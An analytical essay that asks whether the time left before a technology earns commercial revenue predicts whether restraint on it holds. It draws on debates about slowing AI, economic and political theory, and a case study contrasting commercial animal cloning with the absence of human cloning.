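# Time to commercial revenue as a predictor of technological restraint

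## The claim and how to test it

Technological restraint is the choice, on grounds of risk or ethics, not to develop, deploy or sell a technology that someone could pursue. For example, molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, governments agreed to end production of chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and most of the states that began or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. In the 2020s, people worried about advanced artificial intelligence looked to these episodes to ask whether anyone could slow AI too.

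A common answer is that the precedents do not carry over, because in those cases nobody was about to make money. On this view, restraint is easy while a technology is an idea or a laboratory result, and hopeless once firms have customers. People switch between two forms of this claim. The strong form is that restraint fails once revenue is near, which one good counterexample would refute. The weak form is that near revenue makes restraint harder, so that among cases alike in other respects, restraint is more likely to hold when more time is left before the first sales. One or two counterexamples would not refute the weak form, and only comparing cases can settle it.

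### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, comes close to the strong form of the claim. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He argues that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest measures struggle, and that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization can hardly restrain it at all. His case doesn't rest only on money. He also thinks that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that a rival would soon build whatever one company declined to build, and that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. But he welcomes some restraint that has happened anyway. Legislators have passed a few early laws, and some companies have said they will accept real commercial costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists.

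Matthijs Maas gave an earlier and more careful version of the claim in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Maas set out to show that restraint is more common than people think. The examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons, an early Soviet internet, Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, and most of some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Near the end, Maas lists the features that seem to have helped when one country or institution held back on its own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and "no intermediate profitable use cases", a single institution in firm control of the work, and public aversion. Maas judges that AI has these features weakly or not at all.

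An intermediate profitable use is something developers can sell before they reach their final goal. A half-built nuclear aeroplane earns nothing, whereas a language model that falls well short of its makers' ambitions can still have paying users. This is a plausible reason to expect AI to be harder to restrain. But Maas treats revenue as one factor among several, and we can't tell from the list of cases how much revenue mattered. Nearly all the deliberately abandoned technologies on the list were state projects, most of them military, with no private seller for whom revenue could have been close or distant.

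*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a mechanism for the weak form of the claim. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraining it grow. Investors fund data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. AI companies, whose leaders stand to gain a great deal personally, lobby against limits. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the companies' influence reversible but society's dependence difficult to reverse.

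Even some advocates of restraint accept that economic incentives make it harder. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 forum post, argues for holding off on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the smartest humans at nearly everything. The post cites the ban on biological weapons as one precedent, but calls it a relatively easy choice, partly because no direct economic incentive stood in the way. It also acknowledges that the incentives for AGI might be far larger than those for any technology that countries have restricted so far.

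Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues the opposite, that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces acting on them are "feebler than commonly thought". She lists valuable technologies slowed by worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), recreational drugs and human cloning. The list also includes vaccines against strep A, which US regulators banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human cloning and gene editing stand out because many countries barely pursue them, without any explicit agreement, even though a country that went ahead might gain an edge. Grace also cites penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody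 seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace offers the economic value of these technologies as a guess, and the entries differ in how they bear on the claim. Nobody held penicillin back out of caution, so it is evidence of how strongly money drives development, but not of whether restraint can withstand that incentive. Fracking has large sales, and some places forbid it while others welcome it. A strep A vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world but probably much less to the company that made it.

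When Grace's list came up in an online debate about pausing AI, one commenter replied that the technologies people had left alone offered small, distant payoffs at high cost, with a net loss if anything went wrong. AI, the commenter argued, earns back more than its cost within a year, so a society with fewer scruples about it would grow richer, spend the proceeds on more hardware and research, and force everyone else to drop their scruples or fall behind. This argument supplies the reasoning for the strong form of the claim, but its history is its weakest part. The commenter counted medicine and nuclear power among the small payoffs, yet *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, the research group that also published Grace's essay, estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars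 a year.

Others have pointed to restraint on businesses that were making money. Garrison Lovely's Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) cites the Sierra Club's campaign against coal, which helped to close more than a third of US coal plants in its first five years, and the treaty that ended the use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Lovely argues that governments "are not profit maximizers" and care about employment and social stability as well as growth. He also admits that the pursuit of profit may undermine any attempt to regulate AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the broader point that US law slows or burdens drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing, despite willing buyers.

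Most of those examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A licensing exam for hairdressers makes the trade harder to enter but doesn't stop it. Coal is a better example because the plants had customers, but those customers wanted electricity and could get it from another source.

### When, how much, for whom, and at what margin

Both sides tend to treat "there is money in it" as a single fact. It is at least four, and they can come apart.

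The claim concerns time to commercial revenue, which is the number of years between the moment someone proposes restraint and the first substantial sales by those it would bind. For a product already on the market, it is zero. Hindsight makes this hard to measure. Maas observes that people looking back at an abandoned technology often conclude that it was never viable, and that its developers would have rushed to build it had they seen a chance. People can easily make the same mistake about revenue, because a product that a ban kept off the market has no sales, so its revenue looks remote whatever anyone expected at the time. A fair test should therefore use the time to revenue that developers and investors expected when the proposal was being considered.

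The size of a market doesn't determine how soon it will produce revenue. Amodei's reference to trillions is about size, and Grace's list is mostly about size too, so a reply to the list that discusses only delay doesn't address its main point.

The strength of the temptation to pursue a technology also depends on who gets the money. A captured payoff is the part of a technology's value that its developer or seller can keep. A diffuse payoff is a benefit spread over so many people that no single actor gains enough to fight for it. In the cases AI Impacts reviewed, the value at stake ran to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but the temptation facing any one decision-maker might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. It also expects AI's value to be easier to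 capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI a harder case for restraint than either.

A firm can sell at a loss for years while its investors cover the difference. Sales may be enough to create opposition to restraint even without profit, since customers, staff and suppliers all have something to lose. But a business that loses money on every sale has less to defend, and its investors may welcome an excuse to stop funding it. Barnett's point about data centres complicates this, because investors who have already built for future demand have a stake before there are profits, and sometimes before there are sales.

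Revenue is also hard to separate from other causes of restraint. Stigma both deters customers and makes laws easier to pass, so a stigmatised technology may be far from revenue and firmly restrained without one causing the other. A substitute that meets the same demand without the feared harm lets a seller give up the harmful product and keep its customers. Ease of detection also affects restraint. A nuclear plant under construction soon becomes recognisable, as AI Impacts notes, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

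### Scoring the outcomes

Restraint held if the people it bound obeyed it with at most isolated breaches, such as that of a scientist in China who went to prison for editing the genes of human babies. It leaked if people obeyed it in some places while the activity went on in others, often through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to where the rules are looser. It collapsed if those who had imposed or accepted it gave it up. A moratorium, which is a halt meant to be temporary, also held if it ended as planned, with the required precautions in place.

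A ban on something nobody wants will also score as held. The outcome therefore means little until the temptation stands beside it.

Whether restraint prevents a product or withdraws one also matters. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something that already exists. Once a technology is in use, others can copy its designs and learn the skills to make it, and everyone can see its benefits. Withdrawal also harms identifiable firms and workers, whereas those who would have gained from a prevented product may not know it. One would therefore expect bans on unsold products to hold more often than withdrawals of products already on sale, even if sellers' lobbying had no effect.

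Proposals to restrain AI are hard to place on either side of this line. Barnett, Lovely and *If Anyone Builds It* would all let people keep using existing systems but would stop or slow the development of more capable ones. That is nominally prevention, and Barnett expects it to make restraint politically easier. But the firms it would bind already have sales, and they and their investors are counting on the next model to bring in more.

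### What would count against the claim

Restraint contradicts the strong form of the claim if it lasts and binds sellers who were already earning money from the technology. The case is weaker, but still counts, if those sellers moved their customers to a substitute. It then shows that restraint can hold when revenue is near if sellers get to keep most of that revenue.

Cases where restraint failed even though nobody had anything to sell do not contradict the strong form, because "near revenue defeats restraint" does not imply that distant revenue protects it. But if prestige, curiosity or fear of a rival can break restraint on its own, knowing when sales will begin is less useful for predicting whether restraint will hold. The most useful evidence for testing the weak form comes from comparing two uses of the same technique, one with a market and one without, because much else stays the same.

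Six histories offer tests of these kinds: cloning, the screening and editing of human embryos, gain-of-function research, supersonic airliners, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and encryption together with cryptocurrency.

Cloning offers one comparison, since companies sell cloned animals but nobody sells cloned people. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, quotes Richard Seed, who wanted to clone humans, declaring in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he did not. Yet Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, found that nobody had announced an attempt to make a cloned baby in the nearly seven years since scientists proved that human embryos could be cloned, although many countries had never banned it. Embryos offer a second, closer comparison, since clinics sell genetic screening of embryos to would-be parents but nobody sells embryo editing.

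Gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities in order to study them, has almost no sales to lose, so any failure of restraint there needs another explanation. The case also helps separate imposed from voluntary restraint because, as Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) points out, the US government, not the researchers, imposed the funding moratorium of October 2014. Supersonic airliners could sell tickets but were unlikely to make a profit, so they test whether sales alone are enough to defeat a ban.

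CFCs, the refrigerants and spray propellants that damage the ozone layer, are the strongest challenge to the strong form of the claim because they were already on sale when the phase-out began. Encryption looks like the best case for the claim. *Restricting dangerous research* describes how US limits on encryption came under strain in the early 1990s, when online commerce began to need strong encryption and American software firms had to ship weaker versions abroad. Some governments also tried to forbid cryptocurrency trading after people had already begun to get rich from it.

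## What theory predicts about payoffs and restraint

The simplest reason to expect the timing of revenue to matter is that investors value money less the longer they must wait for it. Discounting puts a number on this by shrinking a future sum by a fixed proportion for every year of delay. Suppose a product will earn *R* dollars a year indefinitely, starting *T* years from now, and its developer discounts the future at a rate *r*. Today that income is worth

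$$\frac{R}{r}\,e^{-rT}$$

The fraction *R*/*r* is the value of the income if it starts at once, and the other term discounts that value for the wait. The table gives the result for $1 billion a year at 15%, a rate an investor might demand from a risky venture, and at 4%, which is closer to what a patient government might use.

| Income starts | Value today at 15% | Value today at 4% |
|---|---|---|
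| Now | $6.7 billion | $25 billion |
| In 5 years | $3.1 billion | $20.5 billion |
| In 10 years | $1.5 billion | $16.8 billion |
| In 20 years | $0.33 billion | $11.2 billion |

At a 15% annual discount rate, a company ten years from its first sale has less than a quarter as much at stake as a company earning the same income now. If companies resist restraint in proportion to what it would cost them, the weak form of the claim follows.

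Market size can easily outweigh this effect. At a 15% discount rate, a market of $10 billion a year that opens in ten years is worth $14.9 billion today, more than twice as much as an existing market of $1 billion a year. A tenfold difference in size offsets about 15 years of delay. Anyone who compares two technologies by their time to revenue and ignores market size may therefore misjudge which is more tempting to develop.

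Discounting also does not support the strong form. A future product's present value grows by about 16% with each year that brings it closer, with no jump in the year of the first sale. If restraint really does become hopeless once a technology has customers, something other than discounting must be the cause.

A few corrections widen the gap between current and future sellers. *R* should be what the seller keeps after costs, and a developer must also allow for failure and for the money it has yet to spend. If the $1 billion product that is ten years away has an even chance of working, its value falls from $1.5 billion to about $0.74 billion. If development will cost another $0.5 billion in today's money, only $0.24 billion remains. An existing seller with the same income has nearly 30 times as much to lose. Most of that difference comes from waiting, but a good part comes from uncertainty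 and unspent costs. Because these also tend to shrink as a launch approaches, it will rarely be possible to separate their effects from the effect of waiting in historical cases.

The losses also depend on whether a ban covers sales or research. A five-year ban on sales costs the existing seller about $3.5 billion but costs nothing to a developer that is ten years from market. A research ban that delays that developer's launch by five years costs it about $0.8 billion, before allowing for the chance of failure and costs not yet incurred. A company with no product might therefore support a ban on sales but oppose a ban on research.

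### Why existing sellers fight harder

An industry with a lot to lose may still fail to defend itself. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each benefits from success whether or not they helped. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) illustrates this with ten identical firms that would gain from a law. A firm that lobbies for it alone gets a tenth of the benefit. If a million people would gain, someone who lobbies alone gets only a millionth, so the effort isn't worth making. Large groups can overcome this only with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Professional associations, for example, offer their members journals and insurance.

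Restraint usually protects a large group of this kind. Melnick gives the example of clean air, where each citizen gains a little while the costs of regulation fall on a relatively small number of companies. The argument, which Ostrom notes became known as the "zero contribution thesis", is incomplete, because it would not predict the Sierra Club's campaign against coal plants or many other such efforts. But it explains why sellers start with an advantage.

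Olson's theory also gives a reason why the date of the first sale could matter in itself. An established industry has trade associations, staff whose jobs depend on it, and current income to spend on lobbyists. Olson observes that people who would profit from entering a closed industry almost always lack selective incentives, and that even groups that can organise usually take a long time to do so. Before the first sale, some of the firms that would sell a new technology may not even exist.

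The number and wealth of the prospective sellers matter more to this argument than whether they have begun selling. Olson shows that the group member with the most to gain may act alone, while smaller members benefit without contributing. One rich company that expects to dominate a future market therefore has reason to lobby years before it has a product. A technology that thousands of small clinics would sell should have few defenders until much later, even if both markets were due to open on the same day.

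The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four types of regulatory politics by whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or many, and whether its benefits go to a few or many. This summary follows *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's (1982) review of a book that Wilson edited. The examples in the third column come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford University lecture slide. The last column applies the scheme to technological restraint.

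| Costs and benefits | Type of politics | Example | Equivalent in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pay, few gain | Interest-group | Telecommunications | A ban that hurts one industry and helps the makers of a substitute |
| Few pay, many gain | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes | A ban on a profitable product that endangers the public |
| Many pay, few gain | Client | River and harbour projects | A ban that shields existing firms from a new technology |
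| Many pay, many gain | Majoritarian | Welfare increases | A ban on a technology that has no sellers yet |

As a technology approaches the market, a proposal to restrain it tends to move from majoritarian to entrepreneurial politics. The public still stands to gain, but the costs now fall on firms that know they will bear them. The discounting formula has no such turning point. Restraint is still possible, but somebody, perhaps a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, has to rouse a public that would not have organised itself, and an accident or scandal helps. This person is the "entrepreneur" in entrepreneurial politics. A growing market can also give some companies a reason to support restraint, if it threatens their established business or if they sell a safer product.

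DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. The problem is most serious for a technology that is years from sale. People may not know whether they would be its customers, competitors or victims, so Wilson's scheme predicts little about which side they will take.

Wilson also found that officials' fears shape regulation. To an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, a catastrophe is a drug that causes birth defects, as thalidomide did, rather than the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. That fear gives officials a reason to hold a product back, however close its maker is to earning money. Wilson didn't think any one factor could explain regulation, and compared looking for one to looking for "a single explanation of politics generally,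 or of disease".

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in the 1980s, also expected restraint to become harder with time, but for a different reason. People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes the resulting dilemma. Early on, nobody can predict the harms well enough to justify control, and by the time the harms are obvious, control is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge's own summary, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

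His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are easy to see, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things.

Collingridge's account of late control concerns how much else has come to depend on a technology, which sales measure only roughly. If enough people build their work around a free service, it can become as hard to remove as a profitable one. A lucrative product may be easy to remove if a substitute can be used in the same way, as a new refrigerant might be.

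His account of early control makes it harder to draw lessons from history. If people seldom see a reason to restrain a new technology, the technologies they do restrain early will mostly be those whose harms are easy to imagine in advance, such as a deformed cloned baby or an escaped virus. Early restraint might then hold more often than late restraint because the harms were vivid, even if the absence of revenue made no difference.

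Croy doubts that the dilemma is as stark as Collingridge thought, since people can often predict a technology's effects to some degree. The effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars were in 1908. Croy also questions Collingridge's advice to prefer corrigible decisions, those that people can reverse quickly and cheaply if they prove mistaken. Corrigibility costs money, and someone who can't foresee air pollution can't estimate the cost of monitoring it. A moratorium fits Collingridge's advice if a government can lift it easily, but judging whether it is worth its cost still requires a forecast.

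*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, restates the dilemma for AI and adds that AI advances in months, whereas earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from their main breakthroughs to widespread use. A shorter interval leaves less time to discover harms before the technology is selling and people depend on it.

### When waiting is worth the cost

The arguments so far concern whether people can restrain a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask when people should do so, using a mathematical model of an economy that can adopt a powerful and possibly dangerous technology.

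The economy has many sectors, and each can use either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time and damages every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how capable that technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, though each year without one makes it less likely.

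Now imagine a planner who cares about total output minus damage. In the model's main case, where the damage in every sector would be at least as large as the output, the planner should adopt the new technology in sector *i* once

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the immediate gain. *Q<sub>N</sub>* and *Q<sub>O</sub>* are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, starting with the current belief that a disaster is coming (*μ*), multiplied by the rate at which it would arrive (*λ*) and the chance that the sector couldn't switch back (*η*). The brackets contain a stuck sector's losses, which are the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage (*δ<sub>i</sub>*)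 exceeds the output of the new one. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the two growth rates are *g<sub>O</sub>* and *g<sub>N</sub>*.

Waiting makes adoption more attractive, because the new technology's advantage over the old one grows and a disaster comes to seem less likely. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology in order of how much damage it would do there, starting with the least.

More surprisingly, faster growth in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. And when a technology has a long period of rapid growth ahead of it, a short delay loses little of its total value. In the formula, a higher *g<sub>N</sub>* shrinks *ρ* − *g<sub>N</sub>*, which makes the damage term larger.

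Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The planner should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, because it outperforms the old one earlier, but the more dangerous sectors should wait longer.

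Unlike the planner, private firms count only the damage they themselves would suffer. Putting this smaller figure in place of *δ<sub>i</sub>* lowers the right side of the condition, so firms adopt too early. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation made with AI, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore would fix both problems if the government could set it separately for each sector. A uniform tax could slow adoption but couldn't change the order. To correct the order, the government could instead forbid the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

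This weakens the common argument that a technology is too valuable to delay. In the model, a large payoff can justify a long wait, but only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth justifies adopting the technology sooner.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn about danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology, so waiting always brings information. Collingridge's example of the car is the opposite case, since its worst effects appeared only after millions of people were driving. If harms show up only through use, people learn little from a complete halt, and it may be better to try the technology in a few sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work.

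The model does not include lobbying or a separate point at which revenue begins. It is relevant to the claim because it attributes a rush to the gap between the damage firms suffer and the damage they cause. A firm that expected to pay for most of the harm from its product would have reason to hold back even if customers were waiting.

### Rival predictors

Several other factors could explain why restraint holds in one case and collapses in another, and each would lead to different expectations about the six histories.

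When a seller can switch to a substitute, a ban costs it only the difference between what the two products earn. At a discount rate of 15%, a company that had to switch at once and permanently from a product earning $1 billion a year to one earning $900 million would lose about $0.7 billion. That is less than half of what a ban would cost a developer who expected $1 billion a year from a product ten years away and had nothing else to sell. On this view, restraint should hold for CFCs if other chemicals can do the same jobs, for supersonic airliners because slower jets fly the same routes, and for embryo editing to the extent that screening gives parents what they want. It should fail for encryption because a weak cipher doesn't do the job of a strong one.

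**Self-enforcing treaties.** Regulatory arbitrage can undermine a ban that only one country imposes. The economist Scott Barrett compares many international environmental problems to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by carrying on while the others stop, although all would be better off if all stopped. Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty must be self-enforcing because no world government can force countries to join or stay in it. Its members must threaten countries that leave or stay out with a punishment large enough to matter, and be willing to carry it out even though doing so usually hurts the members too.

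Cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good, a result Barrett calls depressing. In those cases only heavy penalties will deter countries from free riding, and countries often won't impose them. In a simplified version of the dilemma, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that on some problems even three countries can't sustain full cooperation, while on others 200 can.

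Trade restrictions can sometimes be a credible threat. Members of the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and they had reason to follow through because production would otherwise have moved to those countries. Payments to poorer countries made joining more attractive and the threat fairer. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that the same method would work for greenhouse gases, because producing almost anything emits them. He proposes breaking the problem up into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

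Unlike the claim, Barrett's theory implies that existing revenue can help restraint as well as hinder it. Sales abroad give a country a reason to stay out of a treaty, but they also give other countries trade to cut off if it does, a threat they can't make when nobody trades the technology. The theory therefore predicts that restraint on CFCs can hold despite the industry's sales, while some encryption should get past restrictions, because customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators much more easily than a piece of software.

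Stigma puts off customers, makes bans popular, and can make scientists fear for their careers. If stigma explains restraint, bans on cloning people and editing embryos should hold even where clinics have customers waiting. Animal cloning should also continue if people object to the purpose rather than the technique. Stigma would do little to restrain CFCs or encryption, since few people find either disgusting.

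Explaining a ban by stigma is circular if the only evidence of the stigma is the ban itself. Opinion surveys from before the ban would be better evidence. Stigma can also fade once people see a technology's benefits. In vitro fertilisation, for example, was controversial before the first birth in 1978 and later became routine medicine. If having paying customers reduces stigma, then the stigma and revenue-timing explanations partly overlap.

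**Detectability and civilian use.** Countries are reluctant to give up a technology if they can't tell whether their rivals have done the same. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit battleships without inspections because a battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed. Those weapons are harder to tell apart from civilian technology, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it.

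Inspections can help to distinguish civilian from military uses of a technology, but if it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, inspectors looking for violations will also see commercial and military secrets. Nuclear technology is hard to classify from the outside, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But it has few uses and is kept in isolated facilities, so countries have accepted nuclear inspections that they would not allow for satellites.

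Widespread civilian use usually goes along with large revenue, so the two are easy to confuse. Nuclear power helps to separate them because it earns a great deal in a small number of places. For the six histories, this explanation predicts that restraint will hold for supersonic airliners, which are easy to detect by their sonic boom, and will partly fail for gain-of-function research, which looks much like ordinary virology. Encryption should be the hardest of the six to restrain because it is difficult to detect and much of the economy has a legitimate use for it.

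**Military or state demand.** Governments buy things that private buyers would not pay for, and they can wait longer for results. An income that starts in 20 years is worth more than 30 times as much at a discount rate of 4% as at 15%. A government that fears a rival may not care about income at all. State demand could therefore overcome restraint on gain-of-function research, which governments fund to prepare for pandemics. It should not affect restraint on human cloning, because a cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and would have no obvious advantage over any other. State demand can also favour restraint. Governments that wanted to read other people's messages had a reason other than public safety to limit encryption.

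### Where the predictions differ

Some outcomes fit every explanation. For example, distant revenue, stigma and a lack of military interest could each account for the absence of cloned people, so that absence alone can't show which of them mattered. The table lists observations that would distinguish revenue timing from the other explanations.

| Observation | If revenue timing matters most | If something else matters more |
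|---|---|---|
| A ban lasts against firms with large existing sales | Unlikely | Likely if they can sell a substitute, or if a treaty can punish countries that stay out |
| A ban leaks or collapses though nobody is close to selling anything | Unlikely | Likely if governments want the technology or can't detect its use |
| Two uses of a technique are equally close to sale, but governments ban only one | Unlikely | Likely if only one carries a stigma |
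| Developers fight hard over a huge market that is many years away | Unlikely | Likely if a few rich firms expect to capture it |
| Restraint weakens as sales approach, while everything else stays the same | Likely | Unlikely |

The last observation would be the best evidence for the claim, but it is the hardest to find. Falling costs bring a product closer to sale, but they usually also let more people make it, which makes violations harder to detect. By the time firms are earning money from the product, their customers often depend on it too. If restraint fails at that point, it might also have failed if the sellers had been making no money and everyone else had wanted the product just as much.

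## Cloning: animals are cloned for sale, people are not

Comparing two uses of one technique removes some of this confusion. Modern cloning uses somatic cell nuclear transfer, which makes an embryo from an egg and an ordinary body cell, without sperm. Companies sell pets, horses and livestock cloned this way. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the technique to make a child.

### How nuclear transfer works

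To clone an animal, a laboratory takes these steps:

1. It collects an egg at the stage when sperm would normally fertilise it, and removes the egg's chromosomes.
2. It takes a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the animal to be copied. This cell contains a full set of that animal's chromosomes.
3. It places the cell against the emptied egg and applies electric pulses. The pulses make the two fuse and also start the egg dividing, as fertilisation would.
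4. It lets the embryo grow for several days, then transfers it to the womb of a surrogate mother.

Most cloning attempts fail. A skin cell's DNA carries chemical marks that keep the cell working as skin, and the egg that receives the DNA has to reset them before the DNA can direct the growth of a whole animal. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, attributes the high failure rate to incomplete resetting.

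Cloning can take hundreds of attempts to produce one birth, as it did with Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. According to an Oxford University Press textbook, the Scottish team started with 434 eggs, of which 277 fused with a donor cell. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer. The team put them into 13 ewes, and one lamb was born, in July 1996. In reports of some 250 failed attempts before Dolly, each attempt is a fused egg.

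Instead of transferring the embryo, researchers can take it apart after five or six days to obtain stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. This is research cloning, as opposed to the reproductive cloning that made Dolly. Its advocates hoped to grow tissue that carried a patient's own DNA, so that the patient's immune system would accept it.

### A small trade in animals

When Dolly's birth became public in February 1997, it wasn't obvious that anyone would make money from cloning animals. Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* reported that other researchers thought the short-term benefits were unclear, because the method took so much labour and ordinary breeding was still more efficient for producing large numbers of genetically altered animals.

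The first cloning companies struggled. According to Karpf, Infigen claimed a patent on part of the procedure, seems to have earned most of its money from lawsuits, and closed after losing a patent dispute in 2003. Genetic Savings & Clone tried to sell copies of cats and dogs in the mid-2000s, but Biopolitical Times' *How to Make Cloning Pay* reports that the company never turned the technology into a viable business.

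Viagen, a Texas company that began with horses and cattle, has lasted longer. In 2018 it charged $50,000 to clone a dog and $25,000 to clone a cat, while its South Korean competitor Sooam charged $100,000 for a dog, according to Fortune (2018). By October 2026 Viagen charged $50,000 for either animal, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Growing Market for Pet Longevity, Cloning and Cryonics* (2026). Cloning a horse costs about $85,000, Dallas Innovates reported when Colossal, a company trying to recreate extinct species, bought Viagen in November 2025. The best animals are worth far more than they cost to clone. The Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major tournament in 2016 riding six clones of one mare, and Biopolitical Times cites a value of $800,000 for one polo clone.

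Viagen's business doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to The Debrief, but the trade is still small. Particle.news' *Pet Cloning Returns to Focus as Colossal Buys Viagen* reports that Gemini Genetics, a British company that stores pet tissue, holds about 6,000 samples, but only about 50 customers have ordered a clone. At $50,000 each, those orders would total $2.5 million. The Korean cloner Hwang Woo-suk co-wrote a 2022 paper on a thousand cloned dogs. Even if customers had bought all of them at Sooam's price, sales would total only $100 million over many years.

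The pet cloning trade is small, but it has used regulatory arbitrage to get around legal restrictions. Britain and the European Union restrict the production of cloned pets, so Gemini Genetics stores the tissue in Britain and leaves the cloning to American partners. There was little restraint in the United States to begin with, because hardly anyone tried to stop pet cloning there.

### Promises of human clones

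People began promising human clones soon after the news about Dolly. Richard Seed, a physicist, said he would clone hundreds of people, starting with himself and his wife. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years. Both later said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens created humanity, founded the company Clonaid in 1997. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, and the company moved its operations to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. Clonaid never allowed independent tests of the babies, and few people believed its claims.

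These people were promising something that experienced laboratories couldn't do. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, describes how cloned human and monkey embryos kept dying after a few cell divisions. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang reported making stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators soon found that he had invented the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its experiments. It obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 and from cloned human embryos in 2013, when adding caffeine to the culture medium made the procedure work. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy.

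In January 2018 a team in China announced the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer. According to Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018), the team used cells from macaque fetuses and put 79 embryos into 21 surrogates, resulting in six pregnancies and two live births. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported five births using cells from one gene-edited monkey.

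| Animals | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Surrogates per birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Macaques, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Gene-edited macaques, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 | 13 |

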